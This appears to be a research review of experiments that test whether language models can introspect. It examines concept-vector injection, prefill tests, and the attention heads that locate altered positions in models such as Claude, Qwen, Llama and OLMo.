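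A model that correctly reports an ordinary internal state may be guessing from the text. Lindsey avoids this problem by injecting a vector for a concept into the model's internal states. In the best-known version, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength, and the publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. But the injection continued while the model answered, so the model didn't have to read anything from earlier positions.

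### Disowning a word

Lindsey's prefill test depends on earlier positions. A prefill is text that a user writes into the model's side of a conversation. Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled its reply with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

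They could have reached this answer from the text alone, since "bread" doesn't fit the sentence. So Lindsey added the vector for "bread" at the sentence's positions, before the forced reply. Opus 4.1 then became less likely to call the word an accident, and sometimes invented a reason for having said it. The drop was larger than with the vector for another random word. Adding the "bread" vector only at the later question had no similar effect. The test covered 50 sentence-word pairs. The drop was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and smaller in many of the other Claude models.

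The visible text was the same throughout, so the model's answer about its own reply depended on internal states at earlier positions. Lindsey interprets this as the model checking its earlier intention. However, the injection also makes "bread" part of what the model has stored about the sentence. At a later position, the model might compute that "bread" fits this altered context without retrieving what it had been about to say. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities between recomputing the likely reply from the raw words and reading a stored prediction. The result rules out recomputing from the raw words alone, but it doesn't show that the model reads a stored prediction. One could look for such a prediction by patching only the position just before the forced reply, where the model would have made it.

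In a related test, Lindsey again injected a concept only at a sentence's positions, then asked the model either to name a word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models did both far more often than chance. Later positions can therefore retrieve both the injected concept and the original words from the same earlier positions. Naming the concept may still be a direct translation of the state into a word, which the fourth criterion excludes. The result also depended on the prompt's wording, as the Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

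### A "yes" that comes from the cache

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stopped their injection before the question about it began, so the large rise in the probability of "yes" in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B came from the cache. The rise could reflect a general drift towards "yes". The injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, the change on these harder questions was larger than the change on the question about injection.

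Some prompts falsely stated that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights towards a concept, and asked whether the model detected this. With the explanatory document, the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct denials was 84 per cent under the false description and 70 per cent under the true one. The hits under the false description were false statements, because nobody had fine-tuned the weights. The earlier states influenced whether the model said "yes", but the claim it was agreeing to came from the question.

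The effect of the document also varied between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same average fell from 75.2 per cent without the document to 37.9 per cent with it, which is worse than guessing.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify the concept by choosing its number from a shuffled list of nine. Because the answer was a digit, a bias towards outputting the concept's name could not produce it. Using vocabulary projection two layers below the top, they found up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The prediction was right 99.9 per cent of the time for "programming" and never for "cats" or "bread".

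The model can evidently match something in the cache to a concept on the list. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, object that such results show only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises that an injection caused them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and add that the model identified concepts best with a prompt under which it detected injections no better than chance.

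### Reporting where the change was

Asking a model which position changed avoids its bias towards answering "yes". Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that this bias fully explained the apparent detection of injections in Llama-3.1-8B. The same model could still pick the altered sentence out of ten with up to 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent by chance, but only if the injection was in an early layer.

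Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave a model a list of ten labelled words and added a concept vector at one of the words or at none. They asked the model for the label of the altered position, or "none" if no position was altered. They took the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model had no text of its own to draw on. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the words.

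| Model | Correct position named after an injection (%) | Any position named without an injection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0 | 12.2 |

The false alarms are a serious problem in Llama, which named a position in 87 per cent of unaltered prompts when the labels were shuffled digits. The hit rates also come from favourable cases, since Zou and colleagues used only the concepts that had been easiest to locate in earlier trials.

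The researchers then traced how the location reaches the answer. In each model, one or two attention heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, largely determine which position the model gives. These heads attend from the end of the prompt to the token just after the altered word, and that token apparently relays the location. When the researchers redirected the heads' attention to the token after a different word, the model most often gave that word's position, although the effect was weaker in Gemma.

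A separate set of 32 gate heads in the middle layers influences whether a model names any position. Giving these heads their outputs from an unaltered run made the models answer "none" more often, even when the router heads kept their outputs from an altered run. Another test gave the gate heads their outputs from a run with one position altered, and the router heads theirs from a run with a different position altered. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5 per cent.

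Zou and colleagues see this division as support for the fourth criterion, because the alteration doesn't turn directly into a label. But a threshold detector combined with an attention head that looks up the anomalous position would produce the same pattern. Zou and colleagues don't consider this a rival explanation, because they count anomaly detection as a possible first stage of introspection. Singh and colleagues would want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states.

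Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how hard it is to identify which sentence in a prompt has been altered. They changed the model's vectors for one of nine sentences, then compared the model's answer with that of a linear probe on the vector at the prompt's last token. No other vectors were changed directly, so the probe could succeed only if attention had carried some trace of the change to the last token. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published versions from many stages of training.

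| OLMo 3 32B, injection at layer 0 | Probe (%) | Model's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 99.1 | 89.6 |

Early in training, a probe could read the location at the last position, but the model's answers were at chance. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model saw no examples. Even in the released model, accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent when the injection was at layer 6, so a low score may reflect the injection more than the model.

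The probe was also right 37.2 per cent of the time before the model had any training, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing. In other untrained networks, with no question in the prompt, a probe still found the location more often than chance 256 tokens after the list. A large alteration leaves a trace at later positions because of how transformers are built. A trained model could learn to report this trace without any wider access to its own processing, and Rubin and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

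Their result also limits a claim by Zou and colleagues, who infer that the mechanism responds to a vector's meaning because their models could not locate random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. Half the injections in OLMo used random directions, and the model located 89.6 per cent of all injections, so it must have located at least 79 per cent of the random ones. OLMo had to choose a sentence, whereas the other models could answer "none", and its injections covered a whole sentence instead of one word. Either difference might explain why OLMo could locate random vectors and the other models could not.

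### Detecting that something is unusual

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's main test with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent responses and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection, so its true rate of false alarms could be nearly 10 per cent. Both models named the right concept in less than 14 per cent of responses at every layer. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8 per cent were "apple".

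Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without identifying its content. In one experiment on Qwen, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, so the reply had to rely on earlier positions. Qwen then mentioned the injected concept far less often, while detection depended much less on continued injection. In tests that keep injecting during the reply, much of the apparent identification may therefore come from the vector making the model more likely to mention the concept.

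The detection is also open to doubt. At one setting that otherwise gave good results, Qwen agreed in 29 per cent of cases that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3 per cent of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect at that setting. But at many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

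Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no injection into its internal states. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in this condition too, even when they were instructed to distinguish injections from the prompt's influence. Their reports seem to follow from an unusual internal state, regardless of its cause.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues leave open whether the signal in their model could distinguish an injection from a prompt designed to push the model towards a concept. Zou and colleagues partly answer this question. When they replaced one word in a list of ten with the word for the concept and injected nothing, the models named that position in at most about 11 per cent of trials. But another ordinary word in a list is hardly an anomaly, so this control is much weaker than such a prompt.

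### Ordinary intermediate steps

None of these experiments shows a model correctly reporting an unperturbed intermediate step that it could not have inferred from the text. Models do correctly disown a forced word when nothing has been injected into their internal states, but the word's poor fit with the sentence is enough to explain that answer.

Singh and colleagues re-examined two attempts to use ordinary states. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues took short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her, and sorted them into two groups according to the model's hidden states. The model saw examples with their group labels and then labeled new descriptions. The groups largely reflected whether an action was wrong, so the model could succeed by judging the action. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups by a direction unrelated to ethics, accuracy fell nearly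 to the level of always choosing the larger group.

In the second attempt, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly a model's own knowledge competed with a false statement in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to predict which of three levels the measurement fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46 and 54 per cent of the time on the two versions of this task, compared with 50 and 55 per cent for a linear probe that received only the initial embeddings of "France" and "Rome".

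These controls show that the models could have succeeded without consulting their hidden states, but not that they lack access to those states. A model might also fail to learn an arbitrary direction from a few examples even if it can read the relevant vectors.

Models can sometimes predict their own behaviour, such as which word will come fifth in a reply. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. A model may do this by running part of the computation it would use to write the reply, which requires no record of an earlier step. Naphade and colleagues distinguish this ability from reporting on internal activations, which they did not test.

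Testing directly whether later positions can report on ordinary internal states is difficult because the text determines those states, so a researcher can't change them without changing the text or intervening. The closest substitute is to patch in a vector that the model computed on another ordinary prompt, then ask the model how it reached its answer. The question would have to be about something the written answer doesn't reveal, such as whether the model calculated a sum or recalled it.
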